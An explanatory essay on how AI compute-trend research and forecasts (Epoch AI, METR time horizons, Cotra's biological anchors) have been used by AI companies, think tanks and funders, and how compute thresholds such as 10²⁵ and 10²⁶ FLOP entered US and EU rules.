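# How AI forecasts and compute trends have informed governance work at AI companies and think tanks

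## Compute trends, AI forecasts and the people who use them

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. In the most numerical branch of this work, compute trend research, researchers measure how fast developers have increased the computing power used to train AI models, and many extend the trend into the future. OpenAI published an early and much-discussed analysis in 2018. Since then, a small group of researchers has added measurements of cost, hardware and AI capabilities, along with forecasts of when AI might do most human work. Their readers include the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them), policy research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), government departments and foundations. These readers cite the work, commission more of it and in some cases write it into their own rules.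 It is much harder to establish whether they would have acted differently without it.

### What the researchers measure

Researchers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI model, called its training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Companies often keep this number to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it, usually in one of two ways. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 OpenAI post better known as "AI and Compute", contains worked examples of both. The first method is to count the operations in the model's design and multiply by the amount of data it processed. The second uses the speed of the hardware and the length of the training run. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. Multiplying the chips' top speed by that time, and assuming they ran at a third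 of that speed on average, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (a 5 followed by 17 zeros). Counting operations gives nearly the same figure. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to track a quantity that grew 300,000-fold in about five years.

Raw FLOP counts don't reflect improvements in methods, which let an operation in 2025 achieve more than one did in 2020. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, so that researchers can compare models from different years. If developers use 3.6 times as much compute each year, and better methods make each operation 3.0 times as productive, effective compute grows almost elevenfold a year. Those rates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the field, as cited in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The adjustment is less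 certain than the FLOP count, because the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task used to measure it.

Compute is an input to AI models. To measure what those models can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark tends to be useful only briefly, because its scores stop separating the best models once those models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. According to Epoch AI's public dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature gained about 6 points a year.

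METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can run. METR estimates these times for a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour fails about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

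Trend analysis turns these measures into forecasts by fitting a growth rate to past values and assuming that whatever drove the growth will continue. Judgmental forecasts come from people's estimates instead. In a typical expert survey, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits, experts gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions and may not assign them any probability. When Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various amounts of training compute by 2030, it added a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario to its median projection by changing the assumed spending on the largest training run, the number of models per year and the number of models near the top of the compute range. An AI timeline, which estimates when AI will reach a stated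 level of ability, can come from any of these methods. The best-known timeline combined measured trends with a good deal of personal judgment.

### From "AI and Compute" to time horizons

In "AI and Compute" (May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (3.5 in the first version), or grown about tenfold a year. Had it doubled every 18 months, the rate they used for Moore's law, it would have grown twelvefold over the same period instead of 300,000-fold, they wrote in a passage preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They did not claim to know how long the trend would last, but they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon, and concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to begin at once. A later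 addendum extended the data back to 1959, found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, and suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research.

Two years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used compute to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She announced her report, known as "biological anchors", in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, basing her guesses on biological quantities such as the computing done by a human brain, or by all the animals whose evolution led to it. She weighted these guesses by how plausible she found them and, according to Epoch AI's summary, left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Then she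 used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to project how much effective compute a developer could afford in each future year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a developer could afford the required compute by then.

Her forecast gave a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) repeats those figures and explains why she moved her median to about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 most of the people still debating the date put it between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The original forecast missed mainly because her guess for algorithmic progress was too low, and Cotra said she had spent the least time on that input.

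OpenAI's estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months did not hold up either. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added newer models and argued that growth had nearly stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing program from 2017. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) analyzed 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original post. They found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that initially used at least a hundred times as much compute as the rest and doubled only about every 10 months.

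The large-model group explains why OpenAI and Lyzhov disagreed. OpenAI's trend line began with ordinary models and ended at AlphaGo Zero, so the jump from ordinary to large models looked like fast growth. Lyzhov's comparison began at AlphaGo Zero, after the jump. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, and that with fewer than 20 such models, the slower growth might have been noise.

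According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, several of the paper's authors had worked together since 2021 as volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, and they founded Epoch AI after the paper's success. The new organisation soon revised its founders' numbers. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, dropped the intuitive grouping and defined the frontier as the ten models with the most training compute at any given time. It recommended summarising recent growth as four to five times a year, though the estimate depends on which models are included. Frontier growth since 2018 is 4.2 times a year without two AlphaGo systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, and 3.3 times with them. The figure now in use, for frontier language models since 2020, is 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth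 since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025, which shifted attention from the inputs used to build models to what the models can do. METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though the horizons of the newest models have become hard to measure on METR's existing tasks. Measures of ability are also useful when companies do not disclose how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI can sometimes infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it does not trust the method for reasoning models, because they use extra compute when answering and so score higher than their training alone would suggest.

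### Extending the curve from GPT-4

A short calculation shows what such a trend can and cannot do for somebody who has to plan. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, the expected compute of the largest model *t* years later is

2 × 10²⁵ × 5ᵗ FLOP.

At fivefold growth per year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, training compute would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2024. That level later appeared in legal thresholds. Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a suitable check for early 2025. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, reported the launch on February 18, 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. The formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ × 5^(23/12), or about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶.

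The match is within 5%, and it isn't a case of fitting the curve to the answer, because the fivefold rate for frontier language models was already in Epoch AI's article of 2024. But that article gave a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.3 around the rate. Anyone who had made the forecast then should have carried the interval along:

| Assumed growth per year | Trend passes 10²⁶ FLOP | Expected in February 2025 |
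|---|---|---|
| 3.1 times | August 2024 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | May 2024 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 times | March 2024 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 7.3 times | January 2024 | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |

After less than two years, the high and low ends of the range differ by a factor of five. That is precise enough for a planner who needs to know whether models will be ten or a thousand times larger, but not for one who needs to know the month in which a model first crosses a given threshold.

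The dates in the middle column also matter, because the result of the check depends on when it is made and which model it uses. At the end of 2024, the largest numerical estimate in Epoch AI's list of very large models was still 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Google's Gemini Ultra from December 2023, while the trend stood at 3.3 × 10²⁶, almost seven times higher. Grok-3 then closed the whole gap. The trend would have looked badly wrong if the check had used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month as Grok-3 and took an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many people did draw that kind of conclusion at the time. GPT-4.5 was met with disappointment, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how it added to doubts about whether bigger training runs were still worthwhile.

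Some of the estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok-3 as high-precision and those for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as low-precision, and it gives no estimate for several models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1. Since Grok-3, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hardly more than Grok-3's. The same fivefold trend would have given about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Grok 4's release in July 2025. The difference could mean that growth has slowed or that companies now disclose less, and the public data aren't enough to determine which.

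Epoch AI had run a similar test on older data. If training compute had grown by a factor of four to five each year from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020), it would have reached between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the month of GPT-4's release. The estimate for GPT-4 again falls within that range.

### Who uses the work

AI companies care about these curves because they have to plan chip purchases years ahead, decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to need new safety tests, and tell governments what is coming. Governments are also customers for this research. Epoch AI offers commissioned research and consultations, and its *2023 Impact Report* lists the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre among the bodies Epoch AI supported that year.

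GovAI and similar groups work between the researchers and the decision-makers, writing policy papers, proposing rules and advising officials. A measured growth rate helps them argue about how soon a rule will be needed or how many developers it will cover. The people who measure these trends and the people who use them overlap. Lennart Heim was at GovAI when he co-wrote the 2022 paper on the three eras. Its acknowledgments include Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez, whose estimate of the doubling time the paper revised.

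Open Philanthropy both funded AI forecasts and had large funding decisions to make that they could inform. It employed Cotra and asked her for the biological anchors report, and it funded Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the 2022 paper. It also provided most of the roughly $7 million that was to cover Epoch AI's costs until September 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* guessed that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety, and expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra said in 2020 that her conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation, called her method the best available for a best guess at timelines, but conceded that it had little history behind it.

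This closeness makes some citations weaker evidence that an idea has spread. If a GovAI paper cites compute estimates that a GovAI researcher helped produce, that is weaker evidence than a citation from someone outside GovAI.

### Four grades of influence

Influence can range from a footnote to a cancelled product, so it helps to grade it by strength. In an invented example, a research group reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, and Alder, a company that builds AI models, reads the report.

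If Alder opens a safety blog post with the fivefold figure and a chart, and nothing else in the post depends on the figure, Alder has *cited* the forecast.

A growth rate counts as *used as an input* once somebody calculates or argues from it. Alder's planners might use the rate to estimate when three competitors will have models as large as Alder's, and write "within 14 months" in a memo. If the rate were threefold, the estimated date would be later.

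A forecast is *written into a rule* when it, or the measure behind it, becomes part of a standing procedure. For example, Alder has a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model abilities call for which tests and safeguards. The framework could require new tests whenever a model has ten times the effective compute of the last one tested.

The highest grade is *shown to have changed a decision*. Suppose Alder's board minutes for April record a release planned for June. A new forecast comes out in May, and the board then postpones the release to September, citing the forecast. There is then evidence of what the company planned, what it did instead, and why.

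The grades describe how far a forecast can be shown to have reached, which doesn't always match its practical effect. If Alder already tests every model it builds, the tenfold rule changes nothing. A private briefing might persuade an official to drop a plan but never appear in any document.

Most of the available evidence is of the lowest grade and is easy to overinterpret. People often make up their minds first and then cite a number that supports their view. The forecast and the decision may also have a common cause. For example, after a striking new model comes out, researchers revise their estimates and officials start drafting rules, which then cite those estimates. In many arguments, any number of roughly the same size would have supported the same conclusion.

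OpenAI advised governments to consider more funding for academic research, based on an estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. The later estimate was 6 months, or 10 for the largest models, but the advice makes as much sense with either estimate because AI research was getting more expensive in any case. The choice of estimate mattered more in a report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), which used the 3.4-month figure to extrapolate the cost of training and concluded that growth at that rate was unsustainable. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months means an increase of about 200,000-fold, while doubling every 10 months means 64-fold, so the slower rate would have made the projected cost thousands of times smaller. This shows that the forecast affected the report's argument, but showing that it also changed someone's plans would require finding a reader who had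 a different plan before reading the report.

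## What users and funders say about the influence of trend research

The simplest way to find out whether a forecast changed someone's plans is to ask them, and Epoch AI has asked its users a version of that question. It has also published an impact report for every year since 2022, with audience counts and praise from readers. Epoch AI uses all of these reports to ask for donations, so they should contain the strongest claims it is willing to make about itself.

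### What Epoch AI counts

At first, Epoch AI had little influence to report. Its *2022 impact report* describes a group founded that April, with 13 staff (the equivalent of nine full-time) and a grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, and lists better governance as an aim. Epoch AI made a much stronger claim at the start of its 2023 report, announcing "a direct impact on government policies". The evidence later in that report is weaker. Epoch AI had advised British and European bodies and submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on language models, and a British government paper on AI risks had discussed its work. The discussion in the paper is a citation, and the advice may have contributed to policy, but Epoch AI did not name a policy that had changed.

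Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* lists over 200 "notable mentions" in media and reports, 229,000 website users and 1,700 other sites that link to Epoch AI's. According to the report, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai and the US bureau that administers export controls had all cited Epoch AI's data, and the Congressional Budget Office had discussed its study of whether compute could keep growing until 2030. Epoch AI wrote that this study was already helping governments plan infrastructure, but did not say which governments or what they had planned.

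Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists 107 notable mentions, 987,000 website users, and 13 commissioned projects and consultations for 2025. It describes the 107 mentions as double the 2024 figure, but the 2024 report counted more than 200. The growth rates for users, links and newsletter subscribers are consistent with the earlier report. Epoch AI may have adopted a stricter way of counting mentions and recounted 2024, but neither report defines a notable mention.

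Even a consistent count of website users would measure only the size of the audience, because a user could be a minister's adviser or a student. Briefings reach policymakers more directly. In 2025, Epoch AI's staff briefed congressional staffers, the UK's AI directorate and, at an Aspen Institute conference, members of Congress. Epoch AI also held paid consultations with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. The impact report doesn't cover what these officials did with Epoch AI's analysis.

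### The 2025 survey, user by user

In its 2025 impact survey, Epoch AI asked users how its research had supported their work in the past year, and published ten people's answers. The table lists each answer with the highest grade of influence that its wording supports.

| User | What the user reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung, GovAI | Epoch AI is among the organisations he cites most | Cited |
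| Tao Burga, Institute for Progress | It is probably the organisation he cites most | Cited |
| Rishi Bommasani, Stanford | He uses its material in talks, and colleagues at the Stanford AI Index use it extensively | Cited |
| Caleb Withers, Center for a New American Security | Its analysis helps him describe trends in policy reports | Cited |
| Abi Olvera, Golden Gate Institute for AI | People in Washington policy circles trust it | None |
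| Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | He memorises its statistics and uses them for rough estimates | Used as an input |
| Philip Fox, KIRA Center | He and his colleagues relied on its database of chip clusters for a report on Germany's compute strategy | Used as an input |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | He and his colleagues used the ECI to set the rate of software progress in a forecasting model | Used as an input |
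| Luke Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving | Its reports often supply parameter values for a timelines analysis | Used as an input |
| Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | His company applies the "Rosetta Stone" method to its internal models | Used as an input |

Nobody described a forecast that had become part of a rule or changed a decision. The five inputs differ in how close they come to doing either.

Lifland's answer is the easiest to check. His model uses a rate of software progress to calculate when AI will reach certain levels of ability, so a different rate would give different dates. But the result is another forecast, which affects governance only if someone acts on it. Fox describes a longer chain, in which a report drew on the database and then informed conversations with senior German policymakers. He used a record of existing computing capacity, so his answer is evidence for the value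 of the data more than for the value of any forecast.

Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance and policy work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), called AI timelines "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking strategy, meaning that the strategy depends heavily on them. If Epoch AI's figures inform his timelines analysis and the analysis informs the strategy, a changed figure could eventually redirect grants. He did not mention any grant that had been redirected this way, and because his analysis has several parameters, changing one might move the final date very little.

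Shah's answer comes closest to decisions inside an AI company. The Rosetta Stone method, which the ECI grew out of, puts models on one scale even if they have hardly any tests in common. Shah said Google DeepMind uses the method to understand what its internal models can do, which "supports a wide variety of decision-making", but he didn't specify any of the decisions. His colleagues were also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, he said, though he wasn't yet sure they would use the result.

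That caveat makes the rest of his answer more believable, because he separated what the company already did from what it might do. Google DeepMind was also interested in the research before it used the method. It wanted a measuring tool, so it commissioned the paper behind the method and helped write it.

### How Epoch AI asked

Epoch AI asked people it describes as benefiting from its work how its research had supported their own. In doing so, it assumed that the research had helped, and a reader who had found it useless would have had little to say. Epoch AI then chose which answers to print. It does not say how many people it asked or how many replied, so the ten printed answers could be most of what it received or a small fraction.

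The answers can still be true. Several are specific, and the respondents signed them with their names and job titles, where colleagues could read them. They are decent evidence that each of these uses exists, but not of how common they are among the officials and companies that Epoch AI hopes to reach.

Some of the praise also appears more than once. The 2024 report repeats a quote from Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, that was in the 2023 report. In 2025 Epoch AI listed the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, from Lifland's own organisation, among its notable mentions and printed Lifland's survey answer further down the page.

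None of the printed answers describes what the user would have done without Epoch AI, which is a more serious gap. Anderljung might have made the same arguments with someone else's estimates, and Coefficient Giving's staff might have worked out nearly the same parameter values themselves. Lifland could find out for his model by rerunning it with a different rate, but the others would have to guess how they would have worked without the data, and people aren't very good at this kind of guess. A survey could at least include a question about this, along with a request for a document written before the user saw the forecast.

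### How GovAI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute describe their influence

GovAI has asked a similar question, but about its training programme rather than its research. It surveyed alumni of its three-month fellowships for its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The average respondent thought the fellowship had moved their career forward by a year and increased their impact by 50%. These are guesses, and people who enjoyed a fellowship may overestimate its effect. Still, the alumni compared their careers with what they thought would have happened otherwise, and none of the answers Epoch AI published makes that comparison.

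GovAI mostly counts publications, people and access. Its 2024 report lists over 60 research outputs. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the first international report on AI risks, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and leading companies' safety frameworks had all drawn on its researchers' work and expertise. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows as 81 in one place and 74 in another, and the share of alumni who hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship as about 60%.

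According to the same report, Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU code. This is stronger evidence of access than a count of mentions, because a vice-chair helps write the document that companies will follow. GovAI does not say which passages would have been different without him, or whether he brought any trend data to the drafting.

GovAI's 2024 and 2025 annual reports do not name Epoch AI, although Anderljung, who directs GovAI's policy and research work, says he cites few organisations more often. The reports do include compute trend research, but as GovAI's own output. The 2024 report lists *Will We Run Out of Data?*, a paper on the limits of training data by Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla, GovAI's Lennart Heim and others. Epoch AI also claims this paper in its own 2024 report. GovAI's 2025 report lists *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Heim wrote with Robi Rahman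 of Epoch AI and two others.

Annual reports rarely acknowledge sources of data, so the lack of acknowledgement in GovAI's is weak evidence against Epoch AI's influence. The papers the two organisations share matter more, because anyone who added up their reported impact would count some of the same work twice.

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists more than a dozen news outlets under recent major coverage, including Reuters and The Economist. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it had continued to support AI companies in developing their safety policies. This support could well have led to a written rule, but METR did not say there whether the time horizon measure played any part in it. METR does not accept payment for its evaluation work with companies, according to its *Featured Research* page, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access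 to models and free usage.

Press coverage of trend research can spread misreadings as well as findings. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) singles out an article in MIT Technology Review for explaining what a time horizon is and how people commonly misunderstand it. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a post by an outside critic on the forum LessWrong, says that governments seem to be learning from METR's graph, but its author was unsure whether they were drawing good conclusions. The post's example is an article by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group calling for more government action, so it shows that advocates used the graph but not whether any government did.

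The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large studies of judgmental forecasts, makes a more modest claim. On the EA Forum's *Forecasting Research Institute* page, it says it works with policymakers and nonprofits to design practical forecasting tools and test them in experiments. It does not say what policymakers did with the tools.

### Grants, clients and neutrality

Coefficient Giving is by far Epoch AI's largest donor and also uses its research. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists nine grants from the foundation since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million. Nearly half of that came from a single general-support grant of $22,732,096 in October 2026. Donations from other donors with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the listed money. These figures exclude client fees and gifts too small for the list.

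Epoch AI published Muehlhauser's answer in January 2026, before the foundation made its largest grant but after it had already given $21.8 million. A funder has a reason to speak well of a project it has paid for. But a foundation that finds data useful would naturally praise and fund the producer, and $47.8 million is a stronger endorsement than two sentences in a survey. The praise and the funding still reflect the opinion of a single institution. Coefficient Giving also funds GovAI, so when Anderljung cites Epoch AI, one Coefficient Giving grantee is citing another.

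Two of the other respondents have similar ties. Google DeepMind and the AI Index, where Bommasani's Stanford colleagues work, are paying clients of Epoch AI. So the two answers closest to a decision, Muehlhauser's and Shah's, came from a donor and a client. Leopold Aschenbrenner went from user to donor. Epoch AI listed his essay series *Situational Awareness* among its notable mentions for 2024, and in January 2025 he gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a pilot benchmark. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report Open Philanthropy had requested, left GovAI's board in 2024 and now sits on Epoch AI's.

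Outsiders can trace most of these connections because Epoch AI publishes them. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and any agreements with industry on access to data, and it seeks full editorial independence over work it will publish. It also tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising its clients. However, it may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 undisclosed, and it keeps some of its advice to governments on sensitive topics private. That private advice could be where it has the most influence, but outsiders can't check.

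Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, and it takes no side on whether AI progress is good, a question on which its staff disagree. Olvera wrote that all camps trust it and that people in Washington don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning". Its neutrality probably helps explain this reputation, but also makes its influence harder to trace. Anyone can compare a think tank's proposed rule with the law a legislature passes, but Epoch AI proposes no rules. In an example Epoch AI gives, it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover and point out that keeping the number small will require a higher threshold. A legislator who then raised the threshold would have used Epoch AI's work, perhaps decisively, but the bill might contain only the new number.

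## How compute trends entered think tank papers and legal thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On December 8, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Around the same time, researchers at GovAI and elsewhere were writing papers on why a government might regulate AI through compute. Most of these papers contain a chart of growing training compute, but some rely on it much more than others.

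### Where the argument for governing compute needs a growth rate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is crucial to the most capable models and that governments can in practice monitor and restrict it. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and a few other groups.

The first step starts from Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, and compares this growth with the price of chips. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled only every two to two and a half years, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, and developers must also have spent more and built larger clusters. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 1.3 to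 1.4, which leaves a factor of about three for spending.

The conclusion depends on how fast compute grows, but a rough estimate is enough. Sevilla and colleagues gave a slower estimate for the largest models, a doubling every 10 months, and even at that rate spending would have to grow by 60 to 75% a year. The conclusion would fail only if compute grew no faster than chips improved, because a developer could then stay at the frontier on a constant budget.

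Sastry and colleagues rely on scaling laws to link compute to ability. These laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and compute. They describe how a larger model would perform but not when anyone will build one, so this step doesn't need a trend over time.

Their second step hardly uses trends either. It rests on four properties of AI hardware:

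- Large clusters are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 top-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and one estimate the paper cites found only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.
- Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, which they can't do with talent.
- A single manufacturer makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

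All four would still be true if training compute had stopped growing in 2023. Trend data reappears in the policy options, where Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments use public information about compute to estimate what various developers can build now and in the future. Governments would then routinely do the kind of work Epoch AI does. The authors disagreed about which options were desirable, and the paper doesn't recommend any of them.

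### From an example in an appendix to a number in law

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) relied even less on compute trends. It called for governments to set safety standards for the most capable models for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models spread quickly. None of these reasons depends on how fast compute grows. The first is an argument from the limits of forecasting, since a regulator who could predict every new ability would have less need for general precautions.

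Anderljung and colleagues discuss compute in an appendix on how a law might define the models it covers. Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply, and they know a model's planned FLOP in advance but not its capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10²⁶ FLOP as an example threshold. In a footnote, they use Epoch AI's estimates of FLOP per dollar to put the cost of such a run at nearly $100 million or more, which supports their claim that small developers and academics would be exempt. They give no calculation for the threshold itself and wrote that they had no definite recommendation.

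The executive order then used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It is unclear whether officials took the 10²⁶ figure from *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper first came out in July 2023, but its current version dates from November, after Biden had signed the order, so the current text doesn't establish whether the figure appeared first in the paper or the order. Even if the paper used it three months earlier, the two groups might have talked to the same people.

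According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above the threshold, report how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The paper says the threshold was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no company had officially reported one above it.

The EU chose a compute threshold that existing models already met. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute as an initial threshold, intended to capture the most advanced models. Providers of models above it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. When negotiators reached their deal, experts told Fortune (2023) that only GPT-4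 would automatically qualify. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, objected the next day that the threshold was too high because it would cover only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others.

Some secondary accounts say the two numbers were based on Epoch AI's data, but no known drafting record or official's account shows this. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the EU deal to proposals from the Commission and from Spain, which held the Council presidency, but this doesn't show where the figure came from.

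Estimates like Epoch AI's probably played some part in setting the thresholds. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who wanted a threshold just below or just above the best existing model needed an estimate of it. But any estimate between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would have led to the same two round numbers, and officials could have got one from a company or an academic. They also didn't need to know how fast compute was growing. A growth rate helps predict how long a threshold will take to go out of date. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it would cross the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds in about 20 months.

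On the scale of influence used earlier, the compute measure that trend researchers track was written into a rule, but no forecast has been shown to have changed a decision. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that various scholars and AI labs had supported compute thresholds, so the measure could have reached the rule by several routes.

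### What became of 10²⁶

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI launched four weeks later, was the first public model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold. Companies may have reported training runs while the order was in force, but no model known to exceed the threshold came out before it was revoked.

A second federal use of a compute threshold was just as brief. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that applied to "controlled models" above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Trump's own order on advanced models, signed in June 2026, uses benchmarks instead of compute to decide which models it covers. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026)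 explains that agencies must set up a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", with the National Security Agency making the final decision. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access.

State legislation also used the compute threshold. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train. Both figures appear in the *Frontier AI Regulation* appendix and its footnote, so the bill may have drawn on that paper, though a legislator could have taken the operations figure from Biden's order and calculated the cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three academics to lead a report on what to do instead.

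*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises policymakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as changing its value. The laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, kept 10²⁶ as the compute threshold in their definitions of a frontier model. Earlier legal texts had already used that number, so a drafter could copy it without looking at any compute data.

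Other policy groups helped spread compute thresholds without adding measurements. During the EU negotiations, RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper from an international science-policy organisation, proposed defining a frontier model as one whose training compute exceeded a threshold, but left the threshold for others to set. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the EU's categories for American policymakers deciding whether to adopt or avoid them. It gives the 10²⁵ threshold but does not chart the growth of training compute.

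### Is training compute a good enough proxy?

Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, she saw "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Hooker among its 24 authors but states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so her later criticism doesn't necessarily mean she changed her mind.

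Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that regulators can still use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, as long as they then test those models to decide which safeguards are needed. The EU Act works roughly like this, since a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

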